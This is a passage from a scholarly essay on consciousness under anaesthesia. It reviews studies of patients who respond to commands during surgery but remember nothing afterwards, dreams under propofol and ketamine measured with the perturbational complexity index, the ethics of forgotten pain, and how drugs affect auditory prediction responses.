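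The type of anaesthetic seemed to matter once the first ten minutes had passed. Linassi and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of patients on inhaled anaesthetics responded during this phase, against 48 percent of those on intravenous drugs. These estimates give small studies more weight than a simple count does. The simple counts suggest a reason for the gap:

| Anaesthetic after the first ten minutes | Patients | Responders |
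|---|---|---|
| Inhaled | 474 | 121 (26%) |
| Intravenous, dose guided by a brain monitor | 90 | 55 (61%) |
| Intravenous, no monitor | 102 | 32 (31%) |

The high intravenous rate comes largely from three studies that used a brain monitor to set the dose. In two of these, the target was a reading at or above the top of the recommended range, which means fairly light anaesthesia. Of the 32 responders in the bottom row, 23 came from a single trial of midazolam with the opioid alfentanil, a combination the researchers called "general amnesia". The gap is probably due more to dose and choice of drug than to whether the drug is injected or inhaled.

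In the studies that assessed recall, 30 of 485 patients remembered something. According to Linassi and colleagues' list of studies, 203 of the 485 had responded to commands. Even if all 30 who remembered something were responders, 173 of the 203 (85 percent) remembered nothing.

*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) reports the study that the Auckland protocol describes. Of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, 37 (11 percent) responded after the tube went in. Nearly half of the responders signalled pain, although surgery had not yet started, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). None of the responders remembered the commands, but with only 37 of them, the true rate of remembering could still be as high as 8 percent. One of the 338 patients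 clearly recalled the surgery.

Thirty-one of 232 women responded (13 percent), compared with 6 of 106 men (6 percent). The odds of responding (responders divided by non-responders) were about 2.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.7 times as high after adjustment for other factors. With so few male responders, the true odds ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.6. The university's statement that women were three times as likely to respond is too strong, since their response rate was about 2.4 times the men's.

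Patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in had 0.43 times the odds of responding compared with other patients. A single injection can begin to wear off while the anaesthetist waits for the relaxant to work. The anaesthetists chose the method themselves, so other differences between the patients may have contributed. However, the 2017 study found a similar benefit from giving an inhaled anaesthetic during this wait.

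### Could a squeeze on command be unconscious?

A patient's hand can close without the patient feeling anything. Lennertz and colleagues also spoke nonsense statements to patients, to find out whether they were reacting to the meaning of the words. Twitches, or a startled reaction to a voice, should follow nonsense as often as they follow a command. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse.

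If each of these 17 patients had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would come up 4.9 percent of the time, just below the usual threshold of 5 percent. If one patient had switched, making the split 12 to 5, the figure would have been 14 percent. The 17 are also fewer than half of the responders, and most of the others presumably moved after both kinds of sentence. Some may have heard a voice they could not make out and squeezed because they were expecting a command, while others may have moved by reflex. The control therefore makes it likely that some patients understood the words, but not that all did.

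The pain question is a better test because a twitching hand is less likely to close twice on cue than once, and because the right answer depends on the patient's own state as well as on the words.

Patients in these studies have practised the commands, so a sceptic could argue that the word "squeeze" sets off the movement without any conscious experience. In laboratory experiments, words flashed too quickly to see can influence a key press that people have already been told to make. But the unseen word usually just speeds up or slows down a response to something the person does see. It does not start an action by itself, let alone one that depends on whether the person is in pain.

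In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, the anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit describes two studies in which researchers gave commands to 300 lightly anaesthetised patients who had received no muscle relaxant. Such patients often jerk or grimace during surgery, but none of the 300 moved when told to. If light anaesthesia simply leaves some people conscious, a few of them should have responded.

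Pandit proposes that the relaxant itself partly wakes the brain. When the brain signals a muscle to move, it also sends a copy of the signal to the cortex, which compares it with the movement that follows. In a paralysed patient no movement follows, and the mismatch rouses the cortex. He cites a national audit in which accidental awareness was reported about once in 8,000 anaesthetics with a relaxant and once in 136,000 without. He admits that he fitted the theory to known facts and that it yields no new testable prediction. The forearm patients had also been prepared to expect commands, which might explain the difference instead.

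The responders may still have felt something. If Pandit is right, a patient who is paralysed except for one hand is more aroused than an unparalysed patient on the same dose, which makes her more likely to be having experiences. Pandit declines to say whether the movements are signs of consciousness.

In a 2015 debate, Pandit, Russell and Wang disagreed about how to interpret the responses. Pandit ranked them on a scale from no movement to moving unprompted to alert someone. He thought most responders were in an intermediate state he calls dysanaesthesia, impaired enough for surgery to go ahead but with some wakefulness left. Russell and Wang replied that a patient with one working forearm has little chance to show the higher levels, and that the safest policy is to treat any response as awareness. That is sensible advice for an anaesthetist, but it is based on which mistake would be worse,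 so it is not evidence that the patient feels anything. Pandit's intermediate state does not support denying experience altogether, though, because a drowsy, passive patient who dimly senses a voice and a sore throat is still conscious.

When a patient squeezes twice to signal pain, the best explanation is that she is having an experience. Experience is a reasonable explanation when a patient responds only to meaningful commands, and a weak one when a patient also responds to nonsense. If even one of these patients felt something, experience does not always require lasting memory. A sceptic who thinks it does would have to say that all of them, including the woman with whom Tunstall "conversed" by hand signals throughout an operation, responded without experiencing anything.

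Patients who chat under midazolam and later forget it are stronger evidence of experience without lasting memory than the surgical patients are, because almost nobody doubts that people are conscious while they chat. The surgical patients are evidence that the same thing happens when staff believe the patient is unconscious.

### What the squeeze requires

A responder needs working memory for perhaps five seconds to answer the pain question. "Mrs Jones, if you have pain, squeeze my hand two times" takes about three seconds to say, and after the first squeeze Mrs Jones has to keep in mind that one remains.

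The command "Squeeze my hand" demands less working memory. The patient could start to act as soon as she hears the last word, and she only needs to hold three words together long enough to make sense of them. But she still has to hold them, so she is not the missing example of experience without working memory.

Responding also requires some anticipation. When Mrs Jones first squeezes, her brain must already have planned the second squeeze, and following speech normally involves expecting how a sentence will continue. A theory such as Friston's, which requires a conscious creature to model the results of its own possible actions, is therefore compatible with her being conscious, as long as modelling a second or two ahead is enough. Her squeezes don't show that she is thinking about the rest of the operation or about going home.

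Patients in these studies rarely use the free hand unless asked. They may be unable to think even a minute ahead, the drug may have removed their motivation to act, or, as Pandit suggests, the frequent commands may have left them few chances to move unprompted. The lack of unprompted movement is therefore too ambiguous to count as evidence of experience without foresight.

### Which memory theories survive

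These cases count against any theory on which an experience must enter lasting storage to be an experience. Most responders could recall nothing within a day or so, although the older studies tested recall at different times and in different ways. The interviews don't show when the memory failed. Patients may have encoded the squeeze and then lost it within minutes, as expected if propofol disrupts early consolidation in the hippocampus. Some may also have kept an implicit trace. So these cases don't rule out a theory that requires an experience to be encoded but not to last.

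These cases are not evidence against theories that require no new lasting memory, including those of Budson and colleagues and of Edelman. They are also consistent with Dennett's later requirement that an experience be "written down", if a trace lasting a few seconds counts as writing.

Few theorists have ever held that someone who remembers nothing of an operation felt nothing during it. The view is more common as an unspoken assumption among patients and doctors. Patients who respond during surgery and later remember nothing are strong evidence against it.

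### Whether forgotten pain harms the patient

Nearly half of the responders in both the 2017 study and the study of young adults signalled pain. Ethicists disagree about how much the patients' lack of memory affects whether the pain harmed them.

One view holds that everyone has an interest in avoiding pain, so a patient who feels the scalpel is harmed for as long as she feels it. But the worst harm comes from suffering, the distress that pain causes, which includes the fear of more pain. A patient who keeps no memory of the pain cannot dread its return, and she will not have flashbacks afterwards. In one study, as many as 70 percent of patients who remembered being awake developed post-traumatic stress disorder. On this view, an anaesthetist who discovers that a patient is awake may give her a drug that blocks the memory, even without her consent.

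The argument is strong on what happens after the operation but much weaker on what happens during it. A patient who can hold a command in mind for five seconds can probably hold a pain in mind for as long. She may therefore dread the next cut, like the patient on Dennett's imaginary drug, even if the drugs she is given prevent flashbacks afterwards.

Salis and Brenna (2022), in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, argue that felt pain and pain as people remember it and think about it can each harm a person separately. Painkillers deal with the first and amnesia-inducing drugs with the second, so neither type of drug can replace the other. Salis and Brenna add that, whatever the patient experiences or remembers, untreated surgical pain signals raise blood pressure and stress hormones, slow healing and can lead to chronic pain. They know of no hospital that induces amnesia without giving any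 pain relief, and they think none should.

But doctors accept some forgotten pain. When they set a broken bone under conscious sedation, the patient may wince or cry out and be unable to recall it shortly afterwards. Salis and Brenna credit the anaesthetist Andrew Davidson with the point that this practice treats some pain as permissible if an amnestic drug prevents the memory. They argue that pain counts as harm only above a threshold, which varies with the person and the circumstances. This may be realistic, but it gives an anaesthetist little help with a patient who can report her pain only by squeezing twice.

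A thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps to distinguish forgetting a pain from the pain simply being over. A man wakes in hospital, knowing that he needs an agonising operation without anaesthetic, after which a drug will erase his memory of it. The nurse is not sure whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in his place would hope that they had the operation yesterday, although that means much more pain in total.

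The patient dreads today's operation even though he would forget it as completely as yesterday's, so forgotten pain can still matter. Yesterday's pain is easier to accept because it is past. The philosopher Amy Kind reaches a similar conclusion about a drug that blocks only the memory, writing in answer to a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers that "unremembered pain is still clearly pain" (Kind, 2011).

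Patients agree to an anaesthetic before the operation, when any pain is still ahead of them. Bonhomme and colleagues cite a survey that asked people which states of consciousness they would accept during anaesthesia. The answers varied and depended heavily on whether the person might remember the operation and whether it would hurt.

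## Whether dreams under anaesthesia happen while the person is unresponsive

Unlike a patient who squeezes a hand during surgery, a dreaming patient gives no signal at the time, so researchers have to work out afterwards when the dream happened. Clinical studies rarely try to do this. Of the 141 studies that Sikka and colleagues reviewed, only 13 defined dreaming, and nearly all of those counted any recalled experience, other than awareness of the operation, that the patient *thought* had occurred between going under and coming round.

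A patient who reports a dream could be wrong about when it happened. She might have dreamed during surgery, under the full dose, or in the last few minutes before she could respond, as the drug wore off. Or her brain might have composed the dream as she woke, as the cassette theory proposes, and then her report would not be evidence either way about whether she was conscious while unresponsive.

### The perturbational complexity index

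Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, recorded the brains of 18 healthy volunteers during anaesthesia and interviewed them when they came round. Six received propofol, six xenon and six ketamine, all at doses from which nobody could rouse them. The researchers measured the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which does not require the person to do or say anything:

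1. A coil against the scalp sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex while electrodes record the electrical response. The researchers repeat this many times and average the responses.
2. From the average, they estimate which parts of the cortex were active at each instant.
3. They fill in a grid with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each instant in the first few hundred milliseconds. A cell holds a 1 if the activity there clearly exceeds the level before the pulse, and a 0 if not.
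4. They run a compression algorithm on the grid, much as a computer shrinks a file, and count the distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the grid.

The index is this count relative to the count for a random grid:

PCI = c × log₂ L ÷ (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of cells, and H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the share of cells that hold a 1. If a grid has 10,000 cells and 20 percent of them hold a 1, H is 0.72, and a random grid of this kind would need about 540 patterns. The PCI is 0.44 if the real grid needs 240 patterns and 0.24 if it needs 130.

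The score is low if the response to the pulse stays in one spot, because almost every row is blank, or if the whole cortex reacts in unison, because the rows are nearly identical. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place.

| Drug | PCI awake, mean (range) | PCI unresponsive, mean (range) | Response to the pulse | Volunteers who reported dreams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
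| Propofol | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | Weak, and stayed where the pulse landed | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 (0.44–0.53) | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | Strong and widespread, but uniform | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 (0.41–0.58) | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | Widespread and varied, as when awake | 6 of 6 |

One volunteer on xenon thought they had felt something just before waking but could not say what. On an index of consciousness, all the volunteers on propofol or xenon scored 0.30 or lower, and all those on ketamine scored 0.35 or higher. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) had earlier reported scores of 0.19 to 0.31 in clearly unconscious patients and 0.51 to 0.62 in two patients with locked-in syndrome.

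The ketamine result is evidence that the volunteers dreamed while unresponsive, because that is when their brains responded to the pulses much as they do in wakefulness. If the dreams had formed only on waking, the earlier response would be a coincidence.

The propofol and xenon results are harder to interpret. Sarasso and colleagues thought it unlikely that all 12 volunteers had dreamt and forgotten, but acknowledged that people may forget dreams or make them up on waking. The low index doesn't independently prove that these volunteers had no experiences, because researchers have tested the index against people's own reports. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), for example, used 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Forgotten experiences would distort such a test.

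### New analyses of the same recordings

In *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings from 14 people that Sarasso and colleagues had made without pulses. They looked for large-scale patterns of brain activity whose next state could be predicted from the pattern's own past, so that also knowing the past activity of each of 46 brain regions would add little to the prediction.

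Such patterns were more self-contained under propofol and xenon than in wakefulness, but they also varied a great deal, which Milinkovic and colleagues call fragmentation. Under ketamine the patterns were less self-contained than in wakefulness, though part of their waking organisation survived. Ranking the three drugs by how self-contained the patterns were would therefore wrongly suggest that consciousness is more likely under propofol and xenon than under ketamine. The researchers warn against using the amount of such "emergence" as a measure of consciousness, and place more weight on how the patterns are organised.

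Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019) had already used these recordings in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness* to study how steeply electrical power falls as frequency rises. According to Chauhan and Khan's summary of this line of work, the slope steepens under propofol and xenon, stays close to its waking value under ketamine, and correlates with the PCI.

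None of these analyses can separate dreaming from the other effects of ketamine, because in the original experiment everyone on ketamine reported a dream and nobody on propofol or xenon did. A measure that distinguishes ketamine from the other two drugs might track dreaming, or it might track something else ketamine does, such as raising acetylcholine levels in the cortex. Analysing the same few volunteers again cannot remove this problem. Researchers need to compare people who report a dream with people who don't, on the same drug at the same depth of anaesthesia.

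In *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, Darracq, Funk and colleagues (2018) used earlier recordings to show that propofol weakened the fast part of the brain's response to the pulse (30 to 40 cycles per second), while ketamine weakened a slower part (around 8 to 12). They took the loss of fast activity as a sign of unconsciousness and the loss of slower activity as a sign of disconnection. Their findings held up when they compared awakenings with and without dreams from non-REM sleep in seven people, but they did not make this comparison under anaesthesia.

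### Waking people and asking at once

Researchers can make this comparison under an anaesthetic by waking a volunteer repeatedly while keeping the drug level steady. Each time, they ask what he was experiencing and then let him become unresponsive again. Casey and colleagues are among the few who have done this with propofol.

*Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (Valli, Radek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Turku, Finland, with the 39 men from the imaging study *Foundations of Human Consciousness*. Twenty received dexmedetomidine and 19 propofol. The men heard recorded sentences, some ending in a word that made no sense, and squeezed a handle in one hand if the sentence made sense and in the other if it didn't. The experimenters raised the dose until a man responded to none of the sentences.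 They later called his name, nudged his shoulder and immediately asked whether he had dreamed. A full interview followed about seven and a half minutes later, after a brain scan. Some men went through this twice. In the last round, the experimenters raised the dose by 50% and interviewed each man after he had recovered.

In 53 of the 76 interviews (70 percent), the men described an experience from the unresponsive period. In seven, they were sure they had experienced something but could not say what, and in 16 they recalled nothing. The rates for propofol (22 of 30) and dexmedetomidine (31 of 46) were similar. When the researchers later woke the same men from non-REM sleep, the men reported experiences in 47 of 73 interviews (64 percent).

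Five times, a man immediately answered "yes" when asked whether he had dreamt, but could describe nothing in the full interview. If he was right, these experiences failed to reach lasting memory even under good conditions for recall, and their content is unknown.

The Turku results conflict with those of Sarasso and colleagues. Propofol volunteers in Turku described experiences in 11 of 15 interviews even after the highest dose. If the true rate were 11 in 15, the chance that six volunteers would all report nothing would be about 1 in 2,800. Depth of anaesthesia may explain part of the difference, since the Turku doses correspond to mild or moderate sedation. The Turku interviewers also asked separately about dreams, sounds, sensations and the room, and most of their volunteers had been interviewed before and knew what to expect.

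Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, combined repeated awakenings with the magnetic pulse. They gave 20 volunteers enough propofol that only a loud call and a hard squeeze of the shoulder muscle would wake them, then tried to wake them 52 times. The volunteers' answers suggested an experience after 24 attempts and no experience after five. The other 23 attempts gave no usable information because the volunteer did not wake, did not answer or made no sense.

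The study used a version of the PCI that counts how often the brain's response switches between states, so its values are on a different scale. The average fell from 53.6 in wakefulness to 22.1 under propofol, but it did not track dreaming. It was 21.7 before awakenings with an experience and 27.3 before awakenings without one, a difference that was not significant and was opposite to the expected direction. A complexity measure taken from the last minute of ordinary brain activity did not track dreaming either, averaging 0.278 with an experience and 0.270 without.

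The study could have missed a real difference because the "no experience" group had only five awakenings. The pulses also covered about ten minutes, ending a minute before each awakening, and a dream may be much shorter than that. Sleep research suggests that the timing of the pulses matters. Bajwa and colleagues cite an experiment by Nieminen and colleagues in which the brain's response to the pulse differed between sleepers who reported an experience and those who didn't, but only for the pulses just before they woke.

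Even so, the result is a problem for the PCI, because the volunteers reported experiences after most of the awakenings they could describe, yet their scores were in the range usually taken to mean unconsciousness. Either the index misses some dreams, or the dreams began after the pulses.

### Cut off from the surroundings

People who dream under an anaesthetic are disconnected from their surroundings, and the brain activity that accompanies disconnection may differ from the activity that accompanies having no experience. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023) gave 140 men propofol, dexmedetomidine, the gas sevoflurane or S-ketamine, at doses meant to make half of them unresponsive. Another 20 received a placebo. Every two and a half minutes, a recorded voice asked them to press two handles twice. Meanwhile,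 a radioactive form of glucose built up in active brain cells, so a scan afterwards showed how active each region had been during the drug.

The responsive and unresponsive men on each drug had similar concentrations of it in their blood or breath, so differences between them probably reflected their state more than the dose. On propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, the unresponsive men had less activity in the thalamus, a deep brain region that passes most sensory signals to the cortex. On propofol, thalamic activity correlated at −0.79 with the share of the measurement during which the men were unresponsive. On S-ketamine the correlation was +0.16, which is consistent with chance. Only seven men on S-ketamine counted as unresponsive, so the study could have missed a small effect.

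The researchers managed to interview 40 men who had been unresponsive on the other three drugs, and 24 of them described dreams or similar experiences. Lower thalamic activity is therefore a sign that a person has lost touch with their surroundings, not that experience has stopped. People on ketamine seem to lose touch in some other way.

None of the seven participants given S-ketamine could be interviewed straight after the infusion, because they were still too affected by the drug. Casey and colleagues had the same problem, which is why studies that wake people repeatedly have mostly used propofol and dexmedetomidine. Ketamine studies have good recordings from the unresponsive period, but the interviews come late. Interviews after propofol are prompt, but the recordings do not track the dreams.

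### Could the dreams form on waking?

Anaesthetists at Stanford University have tried to bring about dreams by changing how patients wake up (Sikka, Ngo and colleagues, 2026, *Feasibility of a Multicomponent Protocol to Promote Dreaming during Surgical Anesthesia*). Staff suggested dreams to patients beforehand, used propofol for the end of the anaesthetic, left patients undisturbed for at least ten minutes before waking them, monitored their brain activity to guide the awakening, and asked about dreams immediately afterwards.

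Of the 452 patients interviewed, 69 percent reported a dream. The rate was 93 percent among the 57 who received all five parts and about 66 percent among the rest. Almost all the patients missed the same part, the ten quiet minutes, which are hard to arrange in a busy operating theatre. Every patient had heard the suggestion about dreaming, so the suggestion alone cannot explain the gap. But patients were not randomly assigned to a quiet awakening, and those who got one may have differed in other ways.

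The result suggests that many of these dreams happen near the end of the anaesthetic, so a patient who reports dreaming during the operation may well have dreamt after the surgery had finished. According to Stanford Medicine (2024), the team lowers the dose so that the cortex becomes more active while the patient stays sedated, and the dreams may last only minutes, though they can feel much longer. *Reduction in Trauma-Related Symptoms After Anesthetic-Induced Intra-Operative Dreaming*, a letter about two such patients, describes how anaesthetists held them in this state for several minutes, with weaker alpha and stronger beta rhythms at the front of the brain.

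If dreams were composed only at the moment of waking, ten quiet minutes beforehand should make little difference. A defender of the cassette theory can reply that a slow awakening gives the brain longer to compose, or that quiet merely protects a fragile memory. One patient's story fits better with a dream in progress, although it rests on her later memory. Stanford Medicine's *Anesthesia dreaming* describes Mare Lucas, who was dreaming of the birth of her son when she heard her anaesthetist ask whether she was having happy dreams. She was, and as he adjusted the propofol she fell back into the dream.

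The Turku data give mixed evidence on whether dreams form while people are unresponsive or as they wake. On propofol, 10 of the 11 accounts after the final, slower recovery described dreams rather than memories of the laboratory, compared with only 5 of 9 after the first abrupt awakening. This difference would be expected if dreams form as people wake, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance. But after the first awakening, the men who reported dreams had more propofol in their blood than the others who described an experience (a median of 1.20 against 0.79 micrograms per millilitre), whereas they should have had less if dreaming were a by-product of being nearly awake.

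Three of the Turku reports also mentioned a real event from the session that the man could not have expected. He must have taken it in when it occurred, which dates that part of the report, but the dream around it could have come later.

People probably dream while unresponsive, at least under light propofol sedation and in the minutes before they wake. It is much less certain that they also dream at full surgical depth on propofol. The evidence for dreaming during deep unresponsiveness is stronger for ketamine, but four of the six volunteers were still hallucinating or seeing distorted surroundings when they emerged, so some of the experiences they remembered may have happened during recovery.

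### What the dreams contain

All six ketamine dreams in Sarasso and colleagues' experiment were extended, vivid, emotional stories unrelated to the laboratory. In one, which Milinkovic and colleagues reprint in shortened form, the volunteer fell backwards into space and ended up in a futuristic vessel, arguing with acquaintances about an abstract problem. The dreamer decided that all their own earlier beliefs had been wrong, and later searched a room full of machines for a solution that needed technology not yet invented.

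Following an argument requires keeping one claim in mind while considering the next, so some working memory was probably still operating. Searching for a solution involves a goal, and thinking of technology that does not exist yet requires a notion of the future. The dreamer also drew on general knowledge and recognised acquaintances. The reasoning may still have been poor, since a dreamer can feel she has reached a conclusion without taking any steps towards it.

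Propofol dreams tend to be more ordinary. In their review, Sikka and colleagues describe dreams under anaesthesia in general as mostly pleasant and about everyday life. In Stanford University's *Anesthesia dreams show promise for treating PTSD* (2026), the anaesthetist Boris Heifets says the dreams are rarely bizarre, but people lose some of their capacity to think about their own thinking. One of Bajwa and colleagues' volunteers described a dog and a chase and called it very exciting, and being chased is exciting only to someone who expects that the pursuer might catch up.

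A man in Turku dreamt that his girlfriend sat beside him on the bed in the scanner room while they discussed holiday plans. Valli and colleagues quote the dream as an example of what the men described after both anaesthesia and sleep, but do not say which it followed, so it is only weak evidence about anaesthetics. He may not have been planning anything, since a person can dream of a conversation about holidays without working out where to go, but he still had the idea of a future, which K.C. seemed to have lost.

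In 47 of the 53 Turku accounts, the men described people, objects or sensations from the research setting that they had encountered before they lost responsiveness, so they could still recall recent events. Valli and colleagues could not always tell these memories from sounds or touches that the men had dimly perceived while unresponsive. They also note that in 15 interviews a man who had first denied dreaming went on to describe the laboratory, and he may have had some of these impressions during the scan, after he was responsive again.

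Anaesthetic dreams are poor examples of consciousness without memory or foresight. The drugs may stop people from remembering a dream afterwards, but the dreamer still uses older memories and, in longer dreams, connects events and anticipates what comes next. Twenty-one of the 33 Turku reports that included dreaming described a scene that changed over time.

Of the rest, nine described isolated images or sounds in which nothing developed, and three had no sights or sounds, only something like a thought. A single image needs no plot and perhaps no expectation of what comes next, so these twelve come closest to experience with very little memory or foresight. But people could forget a dream in the few minutes between the experimenters' two questions, and an isolated image may be all they remembered of a longer one.

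## Whether sensory prediction and experience come apart

Dreams under anaesthesia are poor evidence on whether experience can occur without prediction, because the dreamers often seem to anticipate things. Sensory prediction is easier to study, since electrodes can record its effects in people who cannot answer questions. Drug experiments can test whether experience continues when sensory prediction stops, and whether sensory prediction continues without experience.

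### Two tests of surprise

In an oddball test, a person hears one tone repeatedly and a different tone occasionally. The extra response to the odd tone, called the mismatch negativity, peaks about 100 to 150 milliseconds after the tone begins, according to the review *Effects of Subanesthetic Ketamine Administration on Visual and Auditory Event-Related Potentials*.

A larger response to the odd tone doesn't prove that the brain expected the regular one, because neurons that respond to the regular tone may respond less as it repeats, while those that respond to the odd tone still respond fully. The same review's main interpretation is instead that the brain compares each new sound with echoic memory, a brief trace of the sounds before it.

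The local-global test rules out tired neurons as an explanation by separating a change within the last second from a break in a longer pattern. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, played 0.7-second sequences of five vowels, starting a new one every 1.5 seconds. The first four vowels were identical, and the fifth either matched them or didn't. The researchers played one sequence ten times to establish it as the usual one, then mixed about 20 exceptions into about 80 more repetitions.

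| Usual sequence | Sequence played | Change within the sequence (local surprise) | Break in the usual pattern (global surprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah ah ah ah ah | ah ah ah ah ah | No | No |
| ah ah ah ah ah | ah ah ah ah ee | Yes | Yes |
| ah ah ah ah ee | ah ah ah ah ee | Yes | No |
| ah ah ah ah ee | ah ah ah ah ah | No | Yes |

In the last row, the surprise is hearing the same vowel five times. Neurons usually respond less to a repeated sound, so a stronger response to the fifth "ah" means the brain has kept track of the pattern over many seconds. Local surprises produce the mismatch negativity, and global ones produce a later response called the P3b. When Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced the test in 2009, they found the global response only in people who were aware of the pattern.

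### Ketamine and the psychedelics

Ketamine usually shrinks the mismatch negativity. *Ketamine-induced deficits in auditory and visual context-dependent processing in healthy volunteers* (Umbricht, 2000) was among the first papers to report this. In *Selective Prefrontal Disinhibition in a Roving Auditory Oddball Paradigm*, 18 volunteers took ketamine and a placebo in separate sessions and heard long runs of one tone before it changed to another. Their response to the change was smaller on ketamine. *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Effects on Speech-Related Mismatch Negativity* reports the same for changes in speech sounds and cites similar results in mice, rats, monkeys and pigeons. But *The effects of a sub-anaesthetic dose of ketamine* (2000) found no change in the mismatch negativity, although the drug reduced the P300, the family of later responses that includes the P3b.

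Most such experiments start with 0.1 to 0.3 mg of ketamine per kilogram and continue with 0.135 to 0.9 mg per kilogram per hour, according to *Potential Mechanisms for the Ketamine-Induced Reduction of P3b Amplitudes*. The starting dose is far below the 1 to 2 mg per kilogram that usually makes people unresponsive. The volunteers were awake, so they were clearly having experiences.

The mismatch negativity normally grows as the regular tone repeats, presumably because the expectation becomes firmer. The review *Mismatch Negativity* describes an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which the people whose response grew least with repetition reported the most trouble with self-control and clear thinking when given ketamine. It suggests that people with a small response, or one that grows little, may be more vulnerable to such effects. Weber, Diaconescu and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical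 Prediction Errors During Auditory Mismatch Under Pharmacological Manipulations*, reanalysed the recordings from Schmidt's 19 volunteers tone by tone, because the brain may make prediction errors at several levels, which averaging over the session would blend together.

Psilocybin has a weaker effect on the mismatch negativity, if it has any. *Effects of the 5-HT2A Agonist Psilocybin on Mismatch Negativity Generation* found no significant reduction in 18 volunteers, and Schmidt and colleagues found none either. The 18 volunteers did worse on a task that required pressing a button whenever the letter X followed the letter A. This requires keeping the A in mind and getting ready for a possible X, so psilocybin may impair anticipation over seconds more than automatic prediction of sounds. But an experiment with 18 people would often miss a modest reduction in the mismatch negativity, because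 it has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction only if the average change is at least about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the changes between people.

In *LSD modulates effective connectivity and neural adaptation mechanisms*, Timmermann, Spriggs and colleagues gave 20 people 75 micrograms of LSD and, on another occasion, a placebo. LSD weakened the brain's response to new sounds and made its response to familiar sounds fade less with repetition. The difference between the two responses can therefore shrink while the brain still responds strongly to both kinds of sound. At lower doses, people on LSD still responded differently to odd and regular tones on every test day, according to *Inter-individual variability in neural response to low doses of LSD*.

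There is much less evidence on DMT. Heekeren and colleagues compared it with S-ketamine in 2008, but only nine volunteers completed every session. S-ketamine reduced the mismatch negativity more than DMT did.

In these experiments the drugs shrank the mismatch negativity or left it unchanged, but none abolished it. The results are averages across volunteers, so a few people might have had no measurable response, but recordings from one person are so noisy that a weak response is easy to miss. The doses were also low enough for volunteers to sit through a long series of tones, so the results do not show what happens to sensory prediction at the doses that produce the most extreme psychedelic experiences.

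### Weaker expectations

In 2019 Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed that psychedelics weaken the brain's high-level expectations, a theory they called REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"). In this theory, as in the account of ego dissolution that Deane builds on, the drugs lower the precision of these expectations, so that sensations, emotions and memories can change them more easily. Carhart-Harris and Friston attribute the effect to serotonin 2A receptors, which are especially common in high-level areas of the cortex.

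The LSD results partly fit this proposal. The review *Psychedelic-Induced Neural Plasticity* interprets them as a partial disruption of the brain's predictions, because the drug affected the response to both new and repeated sounds. The psilocybin results do not fit as well, but a series of tones is not a good test of REBUS. Mancini and Nour (2025), in *If Mismatch Negativity Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain that in predictive theories, beliefs become more abstract and cover longer periods at higher levels of the brain. A drug could therefore loosen someone's beliefs about himself while barely affecting his expectation of the next tone.

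Brain scans provide some indirect support for REBUS. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* describes an experiment in which LSD increased the influence of the thalamus on both sensory areas of the cortex and areas that combine information from several senses. MDMA and amphetamine increased it only in sensory areas. This roughly matches REBUS's prediction that input has more effect on high-level areas under psychedelics. *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics* lists an experiment on 50 volunteers as further support. Psilocybin weakened their slow brain rhythms in regions that include the posterior cingulate cortex, a high-level area near the middle of the brain. But the experimenters estimated the source of these rhythms from electrodes on the scalp, which is difficult for deep regions. Neither the influence of the thalamus nor the strength of these rhythms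 directly measures how firmly the brain expects something.

*Psychedelics relax predictive processing in the post-acute period* (West, Imai and colleagues, 2026) examines the period after the drug's immediate effects. It attributes the relaxed predictive processing to remodelled feedback connections between areas of the cortex. This may help explain why psychedelics can have lasting effects, but it is not evidence about prediction during the experience.

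Even if REBUS is right, it would mean at most that people can have intense experiences while their high-level expectations are weak. They would still be predicting, just as the man with numb fingers still expected his bath to be 30 °C even when he gave that expectation less weight.

Timmermann and colleagues also found that LSD changed the connections that carry signals from higher to lower brain areas. Other researchers had found changes in these connections in people on ketamine, people with schizophrenia and people in states of reduced consciousness. Since people on LSD are conscious, Timmermann and colleagues suggest that the changes reflect how the brain learns from its surroundings rather than how conscious a person is.

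### Surprise in people who have stopped responding

Nourski and colleagues used the local-global test on 11 patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. Seven took the test while awake and then on rising doses of dexmedetomidine, until they no longer responded. Five, including one of the seven, took it during a daytime nap. The patients had to press a button when they heard the unusual sequence.

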